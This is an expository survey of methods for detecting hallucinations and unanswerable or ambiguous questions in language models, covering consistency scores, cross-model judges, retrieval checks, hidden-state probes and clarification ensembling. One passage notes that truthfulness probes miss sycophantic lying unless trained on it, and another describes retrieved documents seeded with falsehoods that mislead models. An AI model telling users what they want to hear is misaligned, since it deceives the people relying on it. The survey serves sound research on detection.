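Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn to recognise hallucination from true statements alone. They assume a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each statement it receives, the detector guesses whether everything the language model can produce is true. It succeeds if its guesses are always correct from some point on.

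They prove that this is possible for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same statements. Computer scientists have known for decades that no learner can do this for most such lists.

The difficulty appears in a simple invented case where a language model produces every statement in a numbered list, and either all the statements are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. After the detector has been shown that statements 1 to 50 are true, the rest may be false, or they may be true but not yet shown. If the detector waits for more evidence before reporting errors, it could wait forever if only those 50 are true. If it reports errors now, it may have to retract the report, and it faces the same choice after every new statement.

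Labelled false statements remove the difficulty, because a single one that the model would produce shows that the model makes errors. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with both true and false examples, detection is possible for every countable list of worlds.

The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is wrong. It leaves out prompts and requires eventual certainty in every possible world, so a detector that is right 90% of the time counts as a failure. It gives no error rate for any real detector, but it supports training detectors on answers experts have marked as wrong.

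### Semantic Energy

One remedy uses information that the model discards when it computes probabilities. A model first gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit and written z, and then converts these scores:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the result. With two tokens, logits of 10 and 5 give the first a probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 20 and 15. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded level is informative, because logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data.

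Their method, Semantic Energy, samples and groups answers as semantic entropy does. It then scores a group by its negative average logit:

U = −(1/n) Σ (1/T) Σ z(token),

where n is the number of samples, the outer sum runs over the answers in the group, and the inner sum runs over the T tokens of each answer. Lower values mean more confidence. Two unanimous sets of answers, which both have a semantic entropy of 0, can have different energies.

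On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.5. With Qwen3-8B, Semantic Energy scored 0.667 on the Chinese questions and 0.621 on TriviaQA. With ERNIE, it scored 0.589 and 0.658, respectively. It therefore ranked unanimous answers better than chance, but misordered pairs of right and wrong answers more than a third of the time in most of these tests.

The main tests compare Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy, although ordinary token probabilities can also differ between one set of unanimous answers and another. Token probabilities might therefore provide some of the same gain without logits, which many commercial services withhold. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly control the size of the logits, so the link between logit size and confidence is partly a side effect of how developers set up and regularise a network.

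### Asking a judge from another provider

A second model can contain knowledge that the answering model lacks. In the invented example, suppose a second model's answers match 40 of the 80 unanimous errors and differ from 60 of the 600 unanimous right answers. Flagging the answers where the two models differ catches the other 40 errors and raises 60 false alarms. Catching those 40 errors with the consistency score would require flagging all 680 unanimous answers.

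Chauhan had each model judge its own answers and those of the other two, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a fourth judge. For each model, the table compares the AUROC of its judgements of its own answers with the best AUROC from the other three judges.

| Answering model | TriviaQA: itself | TriviaQA: best other | PopQA: itself | PopQA: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 0.844 | 0.624 | 0.770 |
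| GPT-4o | 0.573 | 0.651 | 0.643 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.538 | 0.627 | 0.538 | 0.728 |

Choosing the best of three favours the outside judges somewhat, but the gaps are large. Llama benefited partly because its judges were stronger. Judge strength can't explain GPT-4o's result on PopQA, because its best judge there was the much smaller Llama. The judge's independence seems to matter in that case, although a score based on GPT-4o's own token probabilities did even better, at 0.802.

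On HaluEval, a dataset built to provoke hallucinations, outside judges helped less. GPT-4o's judgement of its own answers scored 0.579, slightly above the best outside judge's 0.567. *The DECK Taxonomy*, a conference abstract of the same work, recommends comparing detectors on a small set of questions before deployment. An operator can then see whether a judge alone misses errors that other scores would catch.

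Newer judges still make confident mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five "decision models" with judges that included GPT-6 Sol. The decision models matched or approached GPT-6 Sol at detecting factual errors and errors against a supplied text, at 0.5–10% of its cost, but did worse at detecting faulty logic and failures to follow instructions. Most were less overconfident than GPT-6 Sol, but their confidence only moderately separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones, so a judge's high confidence is a poor reason to skip a further check.

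### Measuring disagreement between models

A detector can also compare models' answers without asking any of them for a verdict. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh and colleagues, mostly at MIT, define three quantities:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers

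cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement.

Similarity measures how close two answers are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model always names Cabot. Of four other models, one also always names Cabot and three always name Holloway. The first model's self-disagreement is 0, but its average similarity to the others is 0.25, so its total uncertainty is 0.75. If it had always named Holloway, three of the four would have agreed with it, and its total uncertainty would be 0.25.

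The researchers describe total uncertainty as the sum of self-disagreement and cross-model disagreement. The self-disagreement cancels out in that sum, leaving the average difference between the model's answers and other models' answers. The total can therefore be high even when the model always repeats the same answer.

The researchers tested the method with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they drew two answers from each of the five models for total uncertainty and ten from a single model for self-disagreement. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, 0.14 on questions asked in conversation, and 0.13 on translation. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model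 disagreement than right ones, so the method catches some confident repeated errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The practical gains are also modest. When the detector used total uncertainty to discard the most suspect fifth of the HotpotQA answers, 69.2% of the rest were right, compared with 66.2% when it used self-disagreement.

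The method works best when models agree on right answers and give different wrong ones, so ambiguous questions weaken it. On AmbigQA, after discarding the fifth of answers with the highest cross-model disagreement, 53.2% of the rest were correct, compared with 59.5% when using self-disagreement and 60.2% when using total uncertainty.

The choice of models also matters, because slightly altered copies of one model would mostly repeat its mistakes. In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh told MIT News that using models from different companies was the simplest solution and worked better than more complex approaches.

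### When the second model makes the same mistake

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If that text repeats a falsehood, each model may learn it, and their agreement makes the error look more reliable. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can make their method underestimate uncertainty. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fit this concern. AUROC improved only a little, and when each method discarded the fifth of answers it rated most suspect, 73.0% of the remaining answers were correct with their method and 75.0% with self-disagreement. They attribute the small gain to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could have the same effect.

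When a model gets a fact wrong despite having learned it, the error may be easier for a second model to catch. *HACK* found that the lists of such errors overlapped by only 9–16% between models, even on questions whose answers both had learned. These errors depend on how a particular model responds to a prompt, whereas a falsehood repeated throughout the training text affects many models at once.

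*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. A more accurate judge may therefore share more of a strong model's remaining mistakes than a weaker judge would.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't show which one to trust. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple-choice questions do make shared errors more likely, because there are few wrong options, and a simple vote gives weak models the same weight as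 strong ones.

The evidence that models are confident in the errors they share is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Both GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were confident in their shared wrong answers, with average agreement among samples of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. But one comparison used only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant. Some questions may also have had wrong answer keys, including one where every model chose D but the listed answer was B.

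Some detectors instead look for contradictions, such as a model accepting both a claim and its opposite, which reveal an error without a reference answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this method also fails when models share a false belief and apply it consistently, because their answers contain no contradiction.

### Checking against documents

Reference documents can supply facts that every available model lacks or gets wrong. A cast list for the 1967 film contradicts "Sebastian Cabot" however often the models repeat it. For longer answers, Chen and colleagues recommend splitting the text into single claims and checking each against suitable sources, such as search results or databases for facts and a proof checker for logic. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability must come from better models or reference texts,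 not from consensus.

This moves the problem to the documents, which may omit the fact or repeat the misconception that misled the models. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested an extreme case in which every retrieved document contained planted falsehoods. Three models from different companies agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. Their agreement showed only that the documents were consistent. The paper favours a design in which a model answers from each document separately and software then combines the answers. That limits the influence of one bad document, but it can't help if all of them are bad.

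Ganesh and Shokri found that retrieval helps overall but can introduce new inconsistencies, so a consistency score may behave differently once a product starts retrieving documents.

A document check also has to test the question the user meant. If a user means the 2016 film without saying so, the model may still answer "Sterling Holloway" every time. A judge model from another company may agree, and the 1967 cast list will confirm the name. The answer then passes every check in this section because it is correct for the 1967 film, which the user didn't mean.

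## Can the model's internal layers reveal missing information?

If a passage about the 1967 *Jungle Book* film doesn't name the snake's voice actor, a model may still answer "Sterling Holloway" in every sample, so consistency scores won't reveal that the information is missing. Some detectors instead check the model's hidden states for signs of missing information.

### Layer-wise usable information

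*Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, called layer-wise usable information, that measures how much a passage helps a model predict the question. How much of a text's information is usable depends on the model. An encrypted passage contains the same information as the original, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use any of it.

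A model normally computes token probabilities only from its last layer, using a matrix called the output head. Kim and colleagues apply the same output head to the vectors at every layer, as if the network ended there. Each layer then gives a probability for each token of the question, based on the tokens before it.

They run the question twice, once after the passage and once alone. For each layer ℓ, they average the negative log-probabilities of the question's T tokens:

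H_ℓ(question | passage) = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p_ℓ(token | earlier question tokens, passage).

They compute the same average without the passage, subtract, and add up the differences over all the layers:

LI = Σ_ℓ [H_ℓ(question | no passage) − H_ℓ(question | passage)].

The paper calls H an entropy, but H measures how improbable the question's actual tokens were, whereas the token entropy described earlier covers the whole vocabulary. At each layer, the difference is positive if the passage makes the question easier to predict and negative if the passage makes it harder. A low total suggests that the passage gives the question little support.

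Here is an invented example for a network with three layers.

| Layer | H without passage | H with passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 (final) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | | 0.8 |

The final layer alone would give a score of 0.3, but Kim and colleagues sum over all the layers because the amount of usable information rises and falls through the network. In their tests, answerable and unanswerable questions were already well separated at layer 6, but later layers sometimes lost or distorted the difference. No single layer was reliable on every dataset.

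### The story about the fish

The paper illustrates the score with a children's story about a fish called Asta, whose friends find a note in a bottle. The story contains the answer to "What was the name of the fish?" but not to "Were they excited?" The table gives the scores for both questions under each of three instructions.

| Instruction | Final layer: name | Final layer: excited | All layers: name | All layers: excited |
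|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this answerable?" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Answer or say "don't know" | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.2 | −6.8 | −7.7 |

Under the first instruction, the final layer gives both questions 0.3, while the sum separates them. But a detector wasn't needed there, because the model correctly identified which question was answerable. It got "Were they excited?" wrong under the other two instructions, where the final layer separates the questions about as well as the sum does.

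The scores also depend heavily on the instruction. With no instruction, the answerable question scores −6.8, far below the −0.4 that the unanswerable question scores under the first instruction. A threshold set for one prompt therefore wouldn't work for another.

### Results on larger datasets

Kim and colleagues tested the score on CoQA and QuAC, which consist of conversations about a passage, and on CondaQA, whose questions involve negation. Half of the questions were unanswerable. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the results come from the smallest. On all three datasets, the score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a higher AUROC than P(True), the final-layer score and semantic entropy, which did particularly poorly.

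They also compared the score with probes that predict answerability from a single layer, a method Slobodkin and colleagues introduced in 2023. The table shows classification accuracy on SQuAD and Natural Questions (NQ), with and without the instruction "Is this answerable?"

| Method | SQuAD: no instruction | SQuAD: instruction | NQ: no instruction | NQ: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers (LI) | 74.8% | 76.4% | 55.9% | 57.3% |
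| Last-layer probe | 51.8% | 59.4% | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| First-layer probe | 26.1% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 21.1% |

The gain is large on SQuAD but no more than one percentage point on NQ. The first-layer figures are hard to explain. If a yes-or-no classifier is right only 17% of the time, reversing its predictions would make it right 83% of the time, better than every method in the table. Either the comparison contains a mistake or the accuracy figure measures something more complicated than yes-or-no predictions. The last-layer probes also did far worse than similar probes in other studies, so this table is weak evidence that summing over layers beats a well-trained probe.

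To turn the score into a probability, Kim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to labelled examples from QuAC. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy. With 100 labelled examples and no instruction, the error was 0.187, compared with 0.398 for a baseline that used the model's own token probabilities. Adding the instruction reduced the error to 0.177 and the baseline's to 0.276. With only ten examples and the instruction, the baseline did slightly better, at 0.312 against 0.343. Even in the best of these results, confidence differed from accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average.

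The score takes little computation, because the second run covers only the question. Kim and colleagues put the total at 1.01 to 1.16 passes through the network, depending on the dataset, compared with 11 for P(True) and 100 for semantic entropy. For semantic entropy, they assume 50 samples per question, each with 20 worked examples in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suggest only five samples.

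### What the score can flag

The score depends on the question and the passage, not on the model's answer. A detector that uses the score can warn that the passage may not support any answer, but it can't distinguish the answer "Sterling Holloway" from "Sebastian Cabot".

The score also differs slightly from a measure of answerability, because a relevant passage can raise it without containing the answer. For example, a passage about the songs in the 1967 film makes a question about the film's snake easier to predict because it mentions the film and its characters, even if it never names an actor. SQuAD's unanswerable questions test this to some extent, because their writers made them look plausible for the passage.

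Without a passage, the two runs are identical and the score is zero for every question. The method therefore can't help with questions that a model answers from memory, such as trivia.

The choice of instruction affects both the overall level of the scores and the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. In a test on 100 examples from QuAC, the average score under "Is this question answerable?" was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones, a difference of 0.001. The irrelevant question "Did your family like cappuccino?" produced a difference of 0.025, and "Do you like your answer?" produced the largest, 0.184. Averages don't show how well the score ranks individual questions, but a difference of 0.001 doesn't fit well with Kim and colleagues' claim that the score reliably separates the two groups under "Is this question answerable?"

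A further test used the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?" Correct refusals had an average score of 0.51 and correct answers 0.47, while wrong responses scored close to zero. Here the score tracked whether the model responded correctly, rather than whether the passage contained the answer. That would help predict errors, but a low score doesn't always indicate missing information.

The paper's title also mentions "ambiguous prompts", meaning prompts with vague or missing instructions. The experiments don't test questions with several readings, such as the Jungle Book question without a date. If the passage is the 1967 cast list, it supports that question well, so there is no reason to expect the score to flag that the user might mean the 2016 film. Staliūnaitė and colleagues have tested whether hidden states predict ambiguity itself.

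A detector can instead use internal signals from the answer. Hajji and colleagues use attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. If the model draws little on the supplied text while writing a name, the name may have come from memory. They average the attention to the input tokens at each step and combine it with the token's probability and the confidence carried over from the previous token. In tests on six open models, this score was better at detecting answers that did not match the supplied text than semantic entropy, which generally failed to detect them. The score can change with the answer, but computing it requires access to the model's attention weights.

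### Probes for unanswerable questions

Unlike layer-wise usable information, a probe needs labelled examples. Slobodkin and colleagues used logistic regression as their probe, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs were the last-layer hidden states of older models such as Flan-T5 and OPT. A probe fitted to one set of passages and questions also worked on other sets.

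Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found the same for six recent open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. They also tested whether a probe for one kind of unanswerable question works on another. Two of their datasets contain maths problems that lack a needed quantity, two contain passages that lack the answer, and two contain questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

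| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths dataset to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage dataset to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between maths problems and SQuAD passages | 0.38–0.94 |
| SelfAware (nobody can answer) to maths problems | 0.46–0.57 |

The first row gives the range of the models' averages. The lowest figure for transfer between maths and SQuAD rises to 0.66 with another reasonable choice of layer. Even so, a probe that recognises a missing quantity may fail to recognise a missing fact, so an operator whose users send both kinds of question would need examples of both.

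Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried to improve transfer with a simpler method. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction. They did this at many layers and positions, then chose the direction that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable" when added to the hidden states. The score for a new question is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction. The best layers were near the middle of the network.

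When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction detected about 82–84% of unanswerable questions, and a trained classifier detected 86–87%. On other datasets, the share detected fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier but only 7.4% for the direction. The best threshold differed between datasets, so an operator would still need some labelled examples from the intended application.

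Adding the direction strongly enough made the models decline 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 95% of answerable ones. This is evidence that the direction affects whether a model declines, and doesn't just correlate with missing answers. But adding it this strongly for every input would make a chatbot useless.

Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 of the method's apparent mistakes and judged that 26 of them came from wrong labels in the datasets. In other cases, the question was ungrammatical or the passage contained the answer in an unrelated context.

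### Does a probe improve what users get?

A detector can rank questions well by answerability and still improve a model's behaviour no more than a simple instruction does. Kamiński and colleagues used probes to make four models decline when the estimated chance that a question was unanswerable exceeded 0.5. For each kind of question, they used a probe trained on the other kinds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes raised the models' scores for correct behaviour by 0.15 to 0.21, but a one-line prompt telling the models to abstain when necessary scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher than the probes.

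The threshold was the main problem. For the two models examined in detail, the probes flagged 94–99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD questions. The probes usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance, but their probabilities were wrong for the new kinds of question.

They also tested conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74–98% of conversations. Probes trained on conversations did much better and improved the models' timing. When a flag triggered clarifying questions, 74–88% of them came while information was still missing, compared with 54–58% of questions asked at random times.

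With better timing, the final answers improved significantly for two of the four models and got worse for one. Even a perfect detector would have added at most 0.08 to the success rate, partly because models often corrected a premature answer once they received the remaining details. A simpler approach, restating all of the user's messages before the final answer, beat the unaided model in all four cases and the probe in two.

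### Probes for wrong answers

Other probes, like those in *HACK*, predict whether an answer is correct, which is closer to what an operator usually wants to know. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.952 for a logistic regression on hidden states, in tests on three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets. None of twelve more complex designs did better. Removing a single direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

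That result comes from controlled pairs of examples, and probes often do much worse outside the setting they were trained in. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but did not detect sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) unless the training data included it. One probe scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, which means it mostly ranked them in the wrong order. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores, which suggests that the hidden states contain a more general signal that probes trained on narrow data do not isolate.

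Chauhan tested transfer in a harder case, the confident fabrications that nearly all output-based scores failed to detect in the DECK experiments. The probes, trained on whether Llama 3 8B's TriviaQA answers were correct, had to distinguish fabricated answers from hedged replies to SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC on new TriviaQA questions | AUROC on SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
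| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 (final) | 0.74 | 0.43 |

All four layers worked about equally well on TriviaQA, but the final layer, which did best there, fell to chance on SelfAware. After correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 remained distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Chauhan considers this signal too weak for a usable detector, and the test included only 36 hedged replies.

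The pattern supports Kim and colleagues' view that a signal present in earlier layers can be absent from the final layer. But it also shows a drawback of adding up every layer, because some layers carry no useful signal or even a misleading one.

### Probes that learn surface wording

A probe may score highly only because it has learned differences in wording between a dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions. SelfAware takes its answerable questions from factual quizzes, while its unanswerable ones come from elsewhere and are often philosophical. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier using only word frequencies, with no access to a language model, could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94. Their probes scored about 0.995 on SelfAware, but much of that could come from the wording.

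With the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict removed, the probes still scored 0.81–0.92, so wording didn't fully explain their performance. Stronger evidence comes from datasets that pair nearly identical inputs. One contains answerable and unanswerable versions of maths problems that differ by a small edit. Another contains pairs of passages in which a paragraph with a needed fact is replaced by a similar paragraph without it. On these datasets, the word-frequency classifier did no better than chance, but the probes still worked well.

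In conversations, however, the probes had no clear advantage over a classifier that used only the user's words. When Kamiński and colleagues compared conversations at the same message number, the classifier scored 0.79 and the probes averaged 0.79–0.81.

Wording can also reveal whether an answer is wrong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, supply prewritten correct and false answers instead of having the model write its own. On HaluEval, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model generated its own answers. Much of the apparent success therefore came from how the dataset's false answers were written.

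Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to be followed by an accurate word, and "True" and "False" were accurate equally often. The probe therefore had to combine the answer with the added word, because it couldn't make the correct prediction from the answer's length or style alone, or from the word alone.

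They trained these probes and ordinary ones on TriviaQA, then tested both on two other datasets. For HaluEval, they used only the questions and had the models write the answers.

| Model | Test data | Balanced probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
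| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better than the other probe on TriviaQA but worse on both new datasets, as we would expect if it had learned shortcuts. However, the two probes also used hidden states from different positions in the text, which may explain some of the difference. The models are small, and an AUROC of 0.57–0.75 on new data leaves many errors undetected.

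Ambiguity affected this test too. The models responded with clarification requests far more often on PopQA, which includes ambiguous questions about obscure people and things, than on TriviaQA. The grading software counted those requests as wrong answers, so a probe that correctly distinguished a sensible clarification request from a factual error would have scored lower.

Bhandari and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks, which beat simple linear probes by 0.05–0.10 on TriviaQA. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that more complex designs add little, though the paired examples in Lee's study may have made the task simpler. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial changes in how the input was presented degraded signals of truthfulness across several model families, datasets and types of probe.

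### Using another model's hidden states

Users of closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini can't access the hidden states needed to compute layer-wise usable information or fit a probe. They could run the same calculations on an open model, but the result would only describe how the open model processes the text.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows that a model's internal layers can still be useful for checking an answer against a supplied text. An open "observer" model reads the passage, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. The method averages the observer's hidden states from a middle layer over the answer's tokens, and a logistic regression uses this average to estimate the chance that part of the answer is unsupported.

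With observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879–0.894 on RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and short texts that six models wrote from supplied material. The same observers scored only 0.418–0.728 when prompted to judge the answers, although the researchers tried just one prompt. In a separate comparison on part of the training data, probing the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the AUROC by 0.054–0.078.

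Surface features explain some of this performance, but probably not most of it. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the best probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

These results seem to contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who found that supervised probes were no better than chance on RAGTruth. The difference may be due to a shortage of training data, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples, 400 of them for training, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090. A probe has thousands of weights to fit, so it can memorise a small training set. Even with 15,090 examples, one unrestricted probe was almost perfect on its training data but scored only about 0.80 on new answers. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers before fitting the probe reduced this problem. The two studies also used different layers,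 and neither tested which difference mattered.

The observer method needs labelled answers as well as a supplied text. All six models that wrote the test answers date from 2023, and most made unsupported statements far more often than GPT-4, whose rate was 9%. On GPT-4's answers, the best probe's AUROC was 0.811. The probe's default threshold worked poorly for the two models with error rates near 10%. On their answers, the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 over all six models. An operator would need to choose a new threshold for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

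## Can a detector tell that the question is the problem?

The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" doesn't specify which film, and a detector that scores only the answer can't identify that omission. Other detectors examine the question, either before the model answers or alongside its answers. If they work, the software can ask "Which film?" when a question is ambiguous and warn only about questions the model can't answer.

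### Prompting a model to spot ambiguity

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to label a question as ambiguous or clear. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five older open models. Each question came with a supporting text, and the prompt included six solved examples. The table gives accuracy for the largest model, Llama 2 70B. The ASQA dataset adds texts to AmbigQA's questions, PACIFIC covers financial tables, and Abg-CoQA consists of conversations about stories.

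| Method | ASQA | PACIFIC | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.8% | 53.5% | 50.5% |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 50.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Yes-or-no prompt with written reasoning | 56.9% | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| Yes-or-no prompt with the model's own list of answers | 44.1% | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Classifier applied to the list of answers | 64.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% |

The yes-or-no prompt did no better than guessing, seemingly in part because the models tended to give the same label whatever the question. The smallest Llama 2 labelled nearly every PACIFIC question ambiguous, for an accuracy of 37%, but flagged only 6% of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA. Newer models do somewhat better, though GPT-4o's 59% in Su and Cardie's test isn't far above chance.

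The last row shows that the model's answers contained evidence of ambiguity that its verdicts didn't reflect. Shi and colleagues had the model list all plausible answers several times and counted how often each one appeared. They then used a random forest, a classifier made of many small decision trees, to judge from these counts whether the question was ambiguous. Two answers that recur in most lists suggest an ambiguous question, while one frequent answer with a few rare ones suggests a clear question and some mistakes.

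For example, when asked who sang "Climb Ev'ry Mountain" in the film of *The Sound of Music*, the model included Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the song, in its list. A simple entropy threshold treated those errors as ambiguity, but the classifier didn't. On ASQA, the classifier reduced false flags from 32.1% to 25.4% but increased missed cases from 7.0% to 10.1%.

These results depend on good supporting passages. When a search engine supplied the passages for ASQA, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.6%. Labelled data also helps a lot. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, reached 73–75% after training on all of each dataset's labels.

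### Measuring the spread of paraphrases

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, look for ambiguity in rewordings of the question. A language model writes 20 of them, and software turns each into an embedding vector of length 1. If one version mentions the cartoon and another the remake, their vectors should point in different directions. The score is essentially

log det(VᵀV),

where the columns of V are the vectors. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors at an angle θ it equals sin²θ, which is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for vectors at right angles. The full method also compresses the vectors and adds a tiny constant, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

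Semantic Volume's accuracy was 58.0% on CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, and 55.7% on AmbigQA. Half the questions in each test were ambiguous, so guessing would score 50%. Prompting ChatGPT directly scored 51.6–57.3% on CLAMBER and 54.0–54.9% on AmbigQA. Semantic Volume's F1 scores were 0.691 and 0.676, only slightly above the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every question.

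Paraphrasing may be the weak point, because a faithful rewording can omit the same information as the original question. For example, "Which actor provided the snake's voice in the Jungle Book?" still doesn't specify which film.

### Clarification ensembling

A more direct approach is to fill the gap in the question and see whether the answer changes. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps.

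1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question.
2. The answering model answers each clarified question several times, and software groups the answers by meaning.
3. Software averages the answer distributions across the clarifications and splits the entropy of the average into two parts.

The split is

total entropy = I(answer; clarification) + average entropy within each clarification.

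The first part, mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received. Hou and colleagues attribute this part to the question. The second part is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.

Suppose the clarifications name the 1967 and 2016 films and have equal weight. The table gives invented answers from four models.

| Model | Answers for 1967 | Answers for 2016 | Total | From the question | Remaining |
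|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both casts | Holloway | Johansson | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Is unsure about 2016 | Holloway | Half Johansson, half Lupita Nyong'o | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Is confidently wrong about 1967 | Cabot | Johansson | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Knows only the 2016 cast | Johansson | Johansson | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first model answers each clarified question with certainty, so the remaining entropy is zero. Its average distribution is split evenly between two names and has 1 bit of entropy, all of which comes from the question.

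Suppose instead that the user names the 1967 film and the model still splits its answers evenly between Cabot and Sanders. The question needs no clarification, so every clarified version is identical and produces the same split. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but now all of it remains after clarification. The decomposition therefore distinguishes this case from the earlier one, although semantic entropy gives both the same score.

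The method can't detect the problems in the third and fourth rows. If the model confidently repeats the same wrong answer about one film, the error looks like knowledge. An ambiguous question looks clear if the model answers "Johansson" whichever film the question names.

The remaining entropy is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. Hou and colleagues interpret it that way only if ambiguity is the sole source of input uncertainty. For example, a request to name any desert animal has several correct answers, and clarifying the user's meaning won't narrow them down.

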